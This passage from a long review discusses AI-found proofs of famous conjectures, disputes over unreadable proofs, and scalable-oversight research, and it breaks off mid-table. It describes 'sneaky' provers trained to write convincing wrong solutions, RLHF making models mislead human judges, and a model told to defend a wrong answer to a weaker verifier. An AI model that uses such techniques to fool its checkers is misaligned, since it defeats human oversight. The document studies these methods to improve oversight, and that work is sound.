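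Two of the three, DeMillo and Lipton, returned to the argument after OpenAI's October release. In *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), they object that someone still has to check the definitions and the checker, and that an unreadable proof is useless even if it is correct. The objection about definitions is the same as the specification gap, and the one about the checker is somewhat weaker now that several independent kernels can recheck a proof.

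They go further than Tao on usefulness. He calls an unexplained proof incomplete, while they think an unreadable one fails to function as a proof at all, because people learn from it only whether the result has been verified. They challenge AI developers to choose one theorem, submit an abstract to an American Mathematical Society meeting, and send someone who can explain the result and answer questions from the floor. The society accepts nearly all reasonable abstracts, so this would be an invitation to discuss the work. Tao demands more, because he makes the ability to give such a talk a condition of publication.

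### The Navier–Stokes proof

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow allow a fluid starting at rest and pushed by a smooth outside force to reach unlimited speed in a finite time. About 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours, and another model formalised it in Lean in another 17. OpenAI describes the prompts, the agents and the Lean check, but doesn't mention anyone reading the proof through.

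Gamburd (2026) wrote shortly afterwards, in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, that as of September nobody had publicly claimed to have read all 166 pages of the proof. At an hour per page, one specialist could read it in about a month of full-time work.

Gamburd sees the OpenAI proof as a step toward truly unreadable proofs. Computers did much of the checking for the four colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture, but people devised the strategies and could explain them. In August 2026 Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge used AI heavily on a related problem about fluids without friction, but Buckmaster could still explain the main ideas to Tao in a half-hour phone call. OpenAI's agents assembled the strategy themselves, starting from human work. Gamburd expects the next step to be proofs so intricate that nobody could follow one in a lifetime, because training doesn't reward models for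 readability.

The phone call also shows that a result can be easy to explain even if its write-up is terrible. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that Buckmaster apologised for one of the three papers he and Alpöge released, saying it "can only be described as AI slop". Buckmaster and Alpöge could presumably still have passed Tao's test.

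Two months later, the Riemann proof arrived without a readable version, much as Gamburd had predicted. But nobody has shown that a readable version is impossible, and a far shorter Lean proof followed within five days. Gamburd compares an unread proof to a promissory note that a trained reader could redeem, and an unreadable proof to an article of faith. The second comparison goes too far, because anyone with a large enough computer can rerun the kernels.

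People also still need to read OpenAI's 166 pages, because the Lean proof doesn't match them. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) uses a small example to show how such a mismatch can hide a mistake. Someone tries to prove that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1, but wrongly factors it as (x − 1)(x + 1)². When asked to put this argument into Lean, ChatGPT wrote a proof with the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted that proof, although the original argument was still wrong.

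Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in the Navier–Stokes work. One written lemma controls the first m derivatives of a function by using m + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest Lean theorem is weaker because it needs m + 5, and it sums a different series. The difference may well be harmless, and they don't say that the written lemma is false.

### Who answers for the work, and what it is for

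People who object to unexplained proofs often combine two arguments. The first concerns oversight, because nobody can answer for the work. The second concerns purpose, because mathematicians want to understand things and the work doesn't help them do so.

Both appear in the Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the day the proof was announced. On oversight, the association wrote that nobody could reasonably claim to understand the proof or be responsible for it, and that AI companies' way of producing proofs seemed designed to excuse people from responsibility. It added that no mathematician could confirm the proof with full certainty. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day, which answers much of that last complaint.

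Certification also narrows what people must take responsibility for. Those who vetted the statement can answer for its meaning, and those who ran the kernels can answer for the check. If both groups did their jobs, nobody needs to vouch separately for each of the 17 million lines. The oversight argument is much stronger when the definitions are private or there is no formal proof. OpenAI credited its 722 manuscripts to "OpenAI", with no human authors, so a reader who finds a problem has no named mathematician to ask.

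A working group convened by Jim Portegies had addressed this in June in the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed. The group holds human authors alone responsible for the correctness of what they publish, whatever tools they use. To help reviewers, it asks authors to disclose those tools, cite earlier results precisely and supply formal proofs where feasible. It suggests that mathematical organisations might also require human descriptions of the central arguments. This suggestion is milder than Tao's rule and treats formal checks and human explanations as complementary.

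Bachman objects in *The Leiden Declaration* that the recommendations protect the culture of mathematics more than its values. That criticism applies less to the advice on reviewing, because precise references and formal proofs help readers in any culture.

The purpose argument applies even if the proof is correct. The Association for Human Mathematics values the Riemann hypothesis because it guided the development of large areas of mathematics, and thinks the new proof fails to advance understanding in the same way. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, say that by definition a proof must be something people can share and understand, and must give them insight. By that definition, the Riemann hypothesis is known to be true but still has no proof. This is partly a dispute about the word "proof", and settling it wouldn't change what anyone can safely rely on.

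A perfect proof checker would answer the oversight argument, at least for theorems with well-vetted statements, but not the purpose argument. A clear explanation, on the other hand, doesn't guarantee that a proof is correct. Readers found Kempe's argument for the four colour theorem convincing for eleven years, although it was wrong. Tao's expert-level talk tests whether the authors understand their main ideas, but a speaker could pass despite a sign error deep in a long proof.

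### Using a result before anyone understands it

A certified theorem is useful straight away. In 1976 Gary Miller described a fast test for prime numbers that is sure to give the right answer if the generalised Riemann hypothesis is true. The new proof establishes the hypothesis, so the test is now sure to be right, and people can run it without knowing why the hypothesis holds. This counts against DeMillo and Lipton's claim that a manuscript has practically no use unless a graduate student can learn a new way of thinking from it.

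Understanding can also come later. De Millo and colleagues themselves noted that hardly anyone understood the technique of forcing when Paul Cohen introduced it into set theory in the 1960s, but by 1979 graduate students were studying it routinely. DeMillo and Lipton likewise mention that Erdős and Selberg found an elementary proof of the prime number theorem half a century after it was first proved.

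The AI proofs show early signs of this. *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* (2026), a study of a different flow problem, takes its similarity variables from OpenAI's Navier–Stokes construction, although no refereed check of the proof existed at the time. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes a talk by the number theorist that nearly overfilled a Cambridge lecture theatre. McBurnett's *After the heroes* (2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

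Cutts (2026), in *AI is turning math into a science*, writes that mathematicians are used to being both the telescope and the astronomer. Cutts suggests that if AI becomes the telescope, they can still study what it finds.

The historical cases are not quite the same, however. Cohen could explain forcing to anyone who asked, while Alpöge says he hasn't mastered large parts of his own proof. Someone also has to volunteer to do the explaining. A famous theorem will attract volunteers, but the 500th manuscript in a bulk release may not, especially if mathematicians get little credit for explaining a result that already counts as proved.

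Tao's rule would change that incentive without stopping anyone from using the result, since the Lean archive would still be online. A journal that followed the rule would withhold only publication, and the credit that comes with it, until somebody could explain the proof.

### Code and science

The purpose argument is weaker outside mathematics. People usually want a program to work, and few want insight from it. De Millo and colleagues gave the example of Reverse Cuthill–McKee, an algorithm that programmers used for years before anyone could prove it was better than an older version. They used it because it plainly performed better. De Millo and colleagues also described SYNCHEM, a program for synthesising organic chemicals. If it synthesised the chemical, it worked, and they thought no formal proof could improve on that test.

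The oversight argument applies almost unchanged to software, and in some ways it matters more there. Unlike the meaning of the Riemann hypothesis, the requirements for a payroll system can change every week, so the people who change the program need to understand it. De Millo and colleagues also warned that designers who believe a program can't fail tend to remove its safeguards. The designers of Euclid, a programming language built for verification, left out special provisions for handling errors because they expected every Euclid program to be verified.

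In science, an explanation also has a practical use that it lacks in pure mathematics. A proved theorem holds in every case its statement covers, but a model that has predicted a hundred experiments correctly may fail on the next one if the conditions are different. A scientist who knows why the model works has a better chance of predicting where it will fail. Jaffe and Quinn thought in 1994 that Thurston's emphasis on understanding might suit the other sciences better than mathematics, because those sciences have much weaker tools for establishing that a result is reliable.

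## The view that models should be trained to write checkable work

Lean can only check work that somebody has stated formally, which leaves out many programs and most scientific analyses. Explaining obscure results afterwards takes up experts' time. Some researchers would therefore train models to write work that people can audit from the start. Outcome-based training doesn't reward clarity, but developers could add a reward for work that is easy to check.

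The simplest way to train models to write checkable work is to reward whatever human raters approve. But raters approve some wrong answers, and training then encourages whatever made those answers convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method for training on people's preferences. Their judges had a few minutes for each answer. After training, the models were no better at answering questions about a text or at writing programs, but the rate at which judges accepted wrong work rose by 24.1% for the questions and 18.3% for the programs.

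Prover-verifier games train a strong model, the prover, to write solutions and a weaker model, the verifier, to tell correct solutions from convincing wrong ones. Part of the time, training rewards the prover for fooling the verifier. Any wrong solution that succeeds becomes a training example for the verifier, so the same trick is less likely to work again.

### The original game

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) took the idea from interactive proofs, a topic in theoretical computer science. In an interactive proof, a powerful but untrustworthy prover tries to convince a trustworthy verifier with limited computing power that the answer to some question is "yes". The verifier is complete if some prover can always convince it when the answer is yes, and sound if no prover can convince it when the answer is no.

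Anil and colleagues made both players neural networks. The prover sees an input x and sends a message z, and the verifier then assigns a probability to each answer. Training minimises these two losses, averaged over many inputs:

verifier's loss = −log p(correct answer | x, z)

prover's loss = −log p(yes | x, z)

The prover therefore always argues for "yes", so the players share a goal when "yes" is correct and have opposing goals when it isn't.

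Whether this produces a good verifier depends on which player commits to a strategy first. If the verifier sees the question before choosing its rule, it can choose "always say yes" or "always say no", whichever is right, and never check anything. If the prover commits first, the verifier can exploit any message that is informative about the answer, so the prover does best by sending uninformative ones. If they choose simultaneously, the verifier may ignore the prover, and neither player would then gain by changing strategy alone.

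The game works as intended when the verifier commits to a rule before seeing the question and the prover adapts to that rule. The players are then in equilibrium, meaning neither can do better, if and only if they have found a complete and sound way of checking.

Anil and colleagues tried the game on toy tasks. In one, the verifier had to decide whether a 10-by-10 image contained a plus sign of a particular colour while seeing only part of the image. The prover learned to send the location of the plus sign or, when there was none, the location of the most misleading patch. To test the verifier, the researchers froze it and kept training the prover against it. The verifier still rejected essentially all false claims, while a verifier trained with a purely cooperative prover accepted them all.

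### Helpful and sneaky provers

Three years later, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI applied the game to language models in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). Their verifier judges a written solution instead of answering the question itself. For a problem x and a solution z, c(x, z) is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and v(x, z) is the verifier's score, from 0 to 1. In its helpful role, the prover writes a solution h(x) that should be right. In its "sneaky" role, the same prover writes a solution s(x) that should be wrong but convincing.

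Checkability then has two parts:

- Completeness: for every problem x, c(x, h(x)) = 1 and v(x, h(x)) = 1.
- Soundness: for every problem x and every prover s from the same family of models, if c(x, s(x)) = 0, then v(x, s(x)) = 0.

The standard is met when the helpful prover always gets the right answer, the verifier accepts it, and no comparable model can get the verifier to accept a wrong one. Kirchner and colleagues point out that a solution can meet this standard without describing how the model found the answer.

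The verifier tries to maximise

R_V = −½ E[ℓ(v(x, h(x)), c(x, h(x)))] − ½ E[ℓ(v(x, s(x)), c(x, s(x)))],

where E is the average over problems and ℓ is a penalty that disappears only when the score matches the truth. The prover tries to maximise

R_P = ½ E[r(v(x, h(x)), c(x, h(x)))] + ½ E[r(v(x, s(x)), 1 − c(x, s(x)))].

The second input to the reward r is 1 if the solution suits the role, meaning it is correct when the role is helpful and incorrect when the role is sneaky. The reward must be higher for any solution that suits the role than for any that doesn't, and among solutions that suit the role, it must increase with the verifier's score.

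Kirchner and colleagues prove that, if the prover can be any fixed rule for turning problems into solutions, equilibria in which the verifier commits first correspond exactly to complete and sound checking. To prove soundness, suppose the verifier gives some wrong solution a score above zero. If the sneaky prover isn't already using that solution, it could earn more by switching to it, so the players are not in equilibrium. If the sneaky prover is already using it, the verifier's score is wrong and its penalty is not zero.

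The last step assumes that the verifier's penalty at equilibrium is zero. This holds if some available verifier judges every solution correctly, but a small neural network may be unable to do that whatever its settings. Real language models also answer with some randomness and can't follow every possible rule. Most importantly, the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will reach an equilibrium. Anil's version of the game has a similar weakness. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) shows that for some problems with a valid way of checking, reaching that game's equilibrium is neither necessary nor sufficient for finding a valid way to check.

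### One round of training

Kirchner and colleagues used a large and a small model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family. They added 100,000 generated problems to a standard set of grade-school word problems, then split the combined set equally between the prover and the verifier so that the two never trained on the same problem.

Each round begins by training the verifier, from the same initial weights every time, on an equal mix of right and wrong solutions from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds. Training pushes the verifier's scores for right solutions above its scores for wrong ones. If it scores a right solution 2 and a wrong one 0, for example, this counts as an 88% chance of ranking the pair correctly, and training adjusts the verifier to raise that chance.

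The verifier then stays fixed while the prover trains. A prompt puts the prover in one of the two roles at random, and the sneaky prompt asks for a detailed, coherent solution with a subtle flaw that changes the answer. The prover writes a batch of solutions, and the verifier scores them. The training program subtracts the batch's average score from each one and sets the rewards. The scores below are made up, but the rewards follow the formula that worked best:

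| Solution | Score relative to average | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, convincing | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| Wrong, convincing | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Right, unconvincing | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong, unconvincing | −2 | −1 | −1 |

A helpful prover that finds the right answer but explains it unconvincingly gets a reward of −1, the same as for an unconvincing wrong answer. Outcome-based training would have given the right answer full reward.

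This formula breaks the theorem's rule that a solution that suits the role must always earn more than one that doesn't. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that followed the rule, but it worked less well. They suspect that the helpful and sneaky solutions quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could distinguish them without checking the mathematics. In later rounds with the better formula, a small model trained to distinguish the two roles did little better than chance.

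In each round, the prover trains until its sneaky wrong solutions score as high as its helpful correct ones. The new solutions are then added to the verifier's training data, both models are reset to their initial weights, and the next round begins.

The sneaky solutions changed a lot over the rounds. One from early in the second round answers a question about leftover lemonade by discussing what the word "lemonade" implies. Two rounds later, a solution about painting an apartment is clear and correct except that it divides 1,150 square feet by 400 and gets 3.25 instead of 2.875. It therefore rounds up to four gallons of paint instead of three and gets the wrong cost.

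### The legibility tax

For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained another prover for correctness alone. It became highly accurate, but its solutions grew longer as it began to solve each problem in several ways. Late in training, its solutions were largely unintelligible, even when the answer was right.

They then recruited 75 people to judge solutions from the different provers, and later excluded four whose results were no better than chance. The judges had 45 seconds to mark each solution right or wrong, without calculators, scratch paper or the internet. They saw a balanced mix of right and wrong solutions and never learned whether their verdicts were correct. The study collected 15,983 judgements.

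OpenAI's research summary *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that judges made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from a model trained only for correctness as on those from a less heavily trained one, and also took longer. The effect was greatest on problems the model couldn't reliably solve, where a human check would be most useful.

Checkability training avoided this. Over successive rounds, judges became faster and more accurate on the helpful prover's solutions, and by the end they judged these as well as they had judged the original model's. The helpful prover also became more accurate, but remained less accurate than the prover trained for correctness alone. This difference is the legibility tax, the accuracy a model loses when it is trained to be checkable as well as correct. OpenAI reports that the method kept half of the improvement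 from training for correctness alone, so the tax was half of that improvement.

The checkable solutions were not especially short. The original model answered a question about the age of a girl's father with only two multiplications. After five rounds of training, the prover first restated the one age given in the question, then stated each calculation before doing it.

Kirchner and colleagues think they may have overestimated the legibility tax, because they trained their model to find the answer and convince the reader in the same text. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026), which uses a separate translator model to convince the reader, suggests another possible cause, the prover's lack of a chain of thought in which to work before writing its solution. Current reasoning models have one, so their tax might be lower.

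### How weak the verifier should be

The method worked when the verifier had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's training compute. Training became unstable when the verifier had only a ten-thousandth. One solution from that run contains repeated promises to define useful concepts and then gives a father's age in dollars. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover's solutions became accurate but hard to read, and the verifier didn't become harder to fool.

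Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a very weak verifier may be unable to check the solutions at all, and that a sneaky prover can easily predict the mistakes of a verifier much like itself. They didn't tune the training settings separately for each size, so some of these failures may be avoidable.

They also tried rewarding the prover only for convincing the verifier, whether or not its answer was right. The verifier generally became harder to fool over the rounds, but human judges showed no significant gain in accuracy. This would suggest that people benefit only if the prover's reward also depends on whether its answer is right, but the evidence comes from a flawed pilot study with ten judges, who had a minute per solution. The judges saw the rounds in order over a month, so they may have improved with practice or grown tired, and either would look like an effect of the training.

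Three of the plots of human accuracy come from this pilot:

| Plot of human accuracy | Study |
|---|---|
| Solutions trained for correctness alone | Main study |
| Helpful solutions, by round | Main study |
| Sneaky solutions, by round | Flawed pilot |
| Helpful solutions with an equal-sized verifier | Flawed pilot |
| Solutions rewarded only for convincing the verifier | Flawed pilot |

The judges' accuracy on sneaky solutions fell over the rounds, perhaps because the flaws became subtler, but fatigue would have produced the same decline. Fatigue could also have hidden a real gain from rewarding convincingness alone. The main results on helpful solutions don't have this problem, because the main study assigned solutions to judges at random.

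### From school problems to research

The main study shows that training against a small model can make text easier for people to judge, but it is weak evidence about experts auditing research. The problems were easy, with solutions that follow a standard pattern, and the judges were not specialists and were told they might not have time to read everything. A judge with 45 seconds mostly needs text that is quick to follow. An expert who spends a month on a proof is more likely to miss a flaw because a technique is unfamiliar or a cited theorem doesn't quite apply, and clearer sentences may not help much with that.

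The training also counted a solution as correct if its final number matched an answer key, so a helpful prover could earn a reward for bad reasoning that happened to reach the right number. Research proofs usually have no final number to compare, and open problems have no answer key. Kirchner and colleagues hope that legibility learned on problems with known answers will carry over to other problems, but they trained on only one set of problems and didn't test this.

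Later work covers much harder mathematics but uses AI judges. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model that both writes and checks competition proofs. Its developers alternated between improving its checking and using the better checker to improve its writing. They also looked for cases where the checker had reported errors that weren't there. When proofs became too hard to check easily, they spent more computing power on checking them and used the results as new training data, without human labels. The model did well on competition problems. However, the aim was correct proofs, and a proof that passes a strong AI checker may still be hard for a person to follow.

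AI checkers can also accept flawed proofs. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) reports a test in which GPT-5, then a leading model, judged 48 AI-written proofs for two hard problems from the 2025 US olympiad. All 48 had critical errors, but GPT-5 accepted seven. Neither giving it a correct solution for comparison nor taking a majority vote over five judgements fixed this.

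An error rate like that matters most when correct proofs are rare. Suppose 5 proofs in 100 are correct and the checker accepts all five. If it also accepts 7 in 48 wrong proofs, it will accept about 14 of the other 95, and nearly three-quarters of the accepted proofs will be wrong. Newer models are probably more accurate at judging proofs, but a developer who uses one to reward proofs still needs to know how often it accepts wrong ones.

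Two human studies from 2025 changed how a model's reasoning is presented to people, rather than how the model is trained. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), 125 participants checked mathematical reasoning significantly better with interactive displays, and liked an interactive graph of the steps best. *HoT* (2025) found that people checked answers to arithmetic and reading problems faster when the model highlighted the facts it had used. Such changes don't affect the model's accuracy, so they needn't carry a legibility tax, but they also don't fix a badly organised solution.

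A more recent result casts doubt on using small models in place of people. In debate, a related method, AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% but didn't help weaker AI judges. A developer who tested debate only on small models would have wrongly concluded that it was useless. In checkability training, the worse mistake would be to conclude that the method works because it helps a small verifier, since a prover could learn to write in a way that helps the verifier but not a person.

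### Questioning the prover

In the games so far, the prover sends one message and the verifier decides. A person auditing a proof would rather ask about the step that looks wrong. In theory, asking questions lets a verifier check far more. With a single message, it can handle roughly the problems in NP, where every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. With many rounds of questions, it can handle PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. Computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP.

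Hammond and Adam-Day designed a game for neural networks in which the verifier can ask questions over several rounds. They replaced the average loss with the worst-case loss, so that a verifier can't make up for being fooled on one input by doing well on the others. With this change, the approximate equilibria in which the verifier commits to its strategy before the prover does match the valid interactive proofs. But finding the worst case is difficult, and the training in their experiments only approximated the theory.

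Hammond and Adam-Day tested whether a weak model could detect bugs with a stronger model's help. They took solutions to coding challenges and had a model insert a subtle bug into half of them, typically by changing about seven characters. GPT-4o acted as the prover and the smaller GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. The best methods with several rounds of questions improved the verifier's accuracy by around 11% over that of a verifier trained alone.

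Some of that advantage arose because the lone verifier had learned only from cases it judged correctly, which made it reject too many programs. When Hammond and Adam-Day corrected this, its average accuracy rose a lot, while the accuracy of the question-and-answer methods changed little. They also warn that these games train a powerful model to mislead a weaker one, and that the same skill might work on people.

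Theorists are trying to reduce the number of human judgements that questioning needs. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops methods for questioning a single prover, with no second prover to argue against it. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) lets the verifier return the prover to an earlier point in the conversation and ask a different question. This is easy when the prover is software, and the restored prover has no memory of the questions it answered after that point.

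*How to Avoid Debate* assumes that the verifier can describe the computation it wants done but lacks the power to carry it out. It leaves open how to check tasks that people don't know how to do, which would include finding a proof that nobody can sketch in advance. Its methods still need testing in practice.

### When the questioner makes mistakes

The theory of interactive proofs treats the verifier as a program that never makes an error. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) replaces that program with a person who sometimes misreads a line or gets tired. The person picks something to check, the AI model supplies the details, and the person carries out the check. The person rejects the claim as soon as a check fails, and accepts it if enough checks pass.

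Let q be the highest chance that a properly executed check passes a false claim, and let c be the lowest chance that the person executes it properly. In the worst case a botched check always passes, so the chance that a false claim passes one check is at most

1 − c(1 − q).

If q is 0.5 and c is 0.98, a false claim passes one check with probability of at most 0.51, and five checks with probability of at most 0.51⁵, or about 3.5%. This guarantee holds however the model adapts its answers, provided that q and c are right for every situation the model could create.

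Extra checks also give the reader more chances to reject a true claim. If the model always answers adequately, a true claim passes five checks with a probability of at least 0.98⁵, or about 90%. With 20 checks, that minimum probability falls to about 67%. A longer review can therefore be worse, especially if the reader has a fixed amount of time and must hurry each check.

A passed check is stronger evidence on some tasks than on others. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a conference schedule that supposedly has no conflicts. If the schedule has to meet 100 requirements and violates one, a randomly chosen check finds the problem only 1% of the time. If the organiser carries out 90% of checks properly, the schedule could have up to an 83% chance of passing 20 checks. Reducing that chance to 5% would take more than 300 checks.

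Spot checks work much better for multiplying large matrices, or tables of numbers. To check whether A × B equals C, the reader picks a random column r of zeros and ones and compares A(Br) with Cr. This takes far less work than multiplying A by B, and if C is wrong anywhere, the two results differ at least half the time. An ordinary written proof is more like the schedule, because a spot check will probably miss one bad step among hundreds of good ones.

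Zhang and colleagues use the matrix example to ask when many small checks are better than one large one. They want a false claim to pass at most 5% of the time and a true one at least 90% of the time. If a person does the whole multiplication correctly with probability 0.938, the chance of accepting a false result could be as high as 6.2%, which is above the 5% limit. Five random checks with the same total effort bring it down to 3.3%, and a true result still passes at least 91% of the time. But these figures depend on assumptions about how tiring each task is, and if the multiplication is somewhat easier, the single check also meets both targets.

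The model hasn't been tested on people, but Zhang and colleagues analysed exchanges, mostly from *Trust but Verify* (2026), in which one AI model challenges the weakest part of another's argument. The results varied widely. On a set of 198 hard science questions, with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 as prover and the smaller Haiku 4.5 as verifier, 93.5% of the answers that Haiku accepted unchanged were right, compared with 51.1% of the rest. On the much harder Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted unchanged 32% of Sonnet's wrong first answers and 25% of its right ones. A stronger pair, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did better on the same questions, with the verifier accepting 37% of the wrong answers and 73% of the right ones.

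Zhang and colleagues also told Sonnet to deliberately defend a wrong answer. Haiku accepted 12 of 198 such answers, and 18 when Sonnet was also told that its questioner was a smaller model, a difference that could be due to chance. These tests cover only two ways of deceiving a verifier, so they can't show how often a prover trained to find the verifier's weak points would succeed.

Zhang and colleagues propose testing whether questioning a model helps people check claims by giving three groups the same claims, tools and total time. One group would check each claim in a single pass, another would make small checks using a fixed file of evidence, and the third would make the same small checks but ask the model for the evidence. Comparing the last two groups would show whether people benefit from the conversation itself or only from dividing the work into smaller pieces.

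## The view that models should solve first and rewrite afterwards

Checkability training makes one model find the answer and convince a reader in the same text, so the model solves fewer problems. Mathematicians usually do the two separately. They fill pages with dead ends and ugly calculations, then write a clean version once they know the result holds. Some researchers want AI systems to work in the same two stages. A solver, trained only for correctness, finds the answer however it can. A separate rewriter, which may be a model, a program or a group of people, then turns the solution into something a reader can check.

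The solver loses no accuracy when the rewriting happens afterwards, so in principle there is no legibility tax. Developers can also improve the rewriter without retraining the solver, and skip the rewriting for results that nobody needs. But the reader audits a text that the solver didn't write, so the audit's reliability depends heavily on what stops the rewriter from changing something important.

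### A solver and a translator

In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Yegon Kim and Juho Lee of KAIST, a Korean university, use a game to train the rewriter. They train a solver for correctness alone and then freeze it. A second model, the translator, rewrites the solver's solutions in one of two roles, and a smaller verifier judges the results.

| Role | What it receives | What training rewards |
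|---|---|---|
| Solver | The problem | A right final answer |
| Faithful translator | The problem and the solver's solution | A convincing version that ends in the solver's answer |
| Sneaky translator | The same, plus the right answer | A convincing solution that ends in a wrong answer |
| Verifier | The problem and a translation | A score that matches whether the answer is right |

Let s be the solver's solution to problem x, and y the right answer. The faithful translation is τ(s), the sneaky one is τ′(s, y), and v is the verifier's score. The translator tries to maximise

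R_T = ½ E[r(v(x, τ(s)), m)] + ½ E[r(v(x, τ′(s, y)), w)],

where m is 1 if the faithful translation keeps the solver's answer, and w is 1 if the sneaky translation ends in a wrong answer. The reward r works as in the original game. The main change is in m, because the original game asked whether the helpful prover's answer was right.

Kim and Lee prove that, when the verifier commits to its strategy first, equilibrium corresponds to a translator that always keeps the solver's answer and a verifier that is complete and sound. Their version of completeness allows the solver to make mistakes. When it does, a perfect verifier rejects even a faithful translation, as an auditor would want.

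When the solver is wrong, though, the theorem's reward gives the faithful translator more for arguing more convincingly for the wrong answer. Kim and Lee therefore changed the reward in training. A faithful translation that scores one standard deviation above its batch's average earns +1 if the solver was right and −1 if it was wrong. Translations that change the answer, or score no better than average, earn −2. The change is sensible, but the theorem no longer describes the game they trained.

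They tested the system on 1,024 grade-school word problems:

| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Trained solver | 57.0% |
| Solver plus faithful translator | 56.9% |
| Single prover in the standard game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so almost no accuracy was lost. But its prompt included that answer and told it to end with the same one, so it only had to copy. The 22.3% also needs some care, since it comes from Kim and Lee's own reproduction of the standard game. They stopped that reproduction at the fourth round because the sneaky prover could no longer catch up. They put the original experiment's figures at about 60% for the checkable prover and 80% for the one trained only for correctness, a much smaller gap.

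The models were small and old, with 7 billion parameters for the solver and translator and 1.5 billion for the verifier. Kim and Lee observed that faithful translations generally became shorter and more structured, but didn't test whether people could check them more easily.

### What a matching answer leaves out

One of the paper's sample problems shows why a human test matters. A library lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next, and the solver must find the total. It calculates 3 × 42 = 126, adds 42 and gets 168. After eight rounds of training, the faithful translation gives the 42 and the 126, then states the answer as 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translation contains the same two steps but gives the answer as 126.

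A reader therefore sees the same working whether the answer is right or wrong, because the only step that could distinguish the two is missing. The translator had been prompted to keep the solver's reasoning and explain every step, but the reward depended only on the final answer and the verifier's score. A verifier that can do the addition itself can judge the answer without seeing the addition written out.

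A translation can also keep the answer and replace the argument. Suppose a solver simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the sixes. The method is invalid, but the answer happens to be right. A translator might write that 16 and 64 are both divisible by 16, which gives 1/4. Anyone who checks this new argument can rely on the result, even though the solver never thought of that argument.

The substitution does matter if the translator presents the division as the solver's own method. The reader would then expect the solver to get 13/34 right, but the solver would cross out the threes and answer 1/4, when the true value is about 0.38. So even when a substituted argument supports an answer well, it can mislead readers about the system that produced the answer. The same risk arises when someone reads an explanation of a scientific analysis to find out which data the model used.

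Checking that the answers match doesn't test a rewritten proof, because every purported proof of a theorem ends with that theorem. A translator could replace a valid proof with an invalid one and still count as faithful by Kim and Lee's definition, so a person or a machine has to check the new proof itself.

A record of how the solver found its proof may not help the reader much either. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen discusses an August 2026 proof that OpenAI's model found for a problem he had left open in 2016. The proof starts where his paper stopped, and he presumes it is correct because there is a Lean version. But he expects to need time to digest it, and he found the reasoning document OpenAI supplied "interesting but opaque".

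### Shortening formal proofs

Rewriting is much safer when the solution is a Lean proof, because Lean can check that a shorter proof proposed by a program still proves the same theorem. The program can therefore change the argument completely without putting the result at risk.

The simplest method is to delete steps and see whether the proof still works. Suppose step 3 is unnecessary, and step 2 proves a fact that only step 3 uses. Deleting step 2 first breaks step 3, so Lean rejects the proof. Once step 3 is gone, step 2 can go too. The program in *NanoProof* (2026) therefore starts again after each successful deletion. In a representative training run, it simplified 59% of the proofs with more than one step, though this doesn't show how much text it removed. *NanoProof* also reports that an interface to Lean had accepted some invalid proofs, so the developers export every finished proof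 and check it separately.

Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) went further in *ProofOptimizer* and trained a 7-billion-parameter model to rewrite proofs. They were motivated by the long proofs that provers produce when they are rewarded only for correctness. For example, Seed-Prover's Lean proof of the first problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad has 4,357 lines and 16 times as many characters as the informal proof.

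To get training data, Gu and colleagues had an existing prover write proofs of 145,000 small theorems. Their model proposed four simplifications of each proof, and Lean checked which were valid. The model then trained on the shortest valid version if it was at least 20% shorter than the original. They repeated this for three rounds, without using any simplified proofs written by people.

They also trained a version with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for the fraction of each proof it removed. With one attempt per proof, this version shortened proofs from miniF2F, a set of competition-style problems, by an average of 63.6%, compared with 49.0% for the version without reinforcement learning. With 32 attempts per proof, it did slightly worse than the other version, 70.9% against 72.3%, because reinforcement learning had made its attempts less varied.

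The best results came from repetition. The program generates many candidates, keeps the shortest valid one and uses it as the starting point for the next round. Over eight rounds it tried 2,432 candidates per proof on the two standard benchmarks, and it used about ten times as much sampling on the olympiad proofs. Lengths are in Lean tokens:

| Proofs | Number | Average length before | Average length after | Reduction per proof |
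|---|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F | 194 | 334 | 75 | 87.9% on average |
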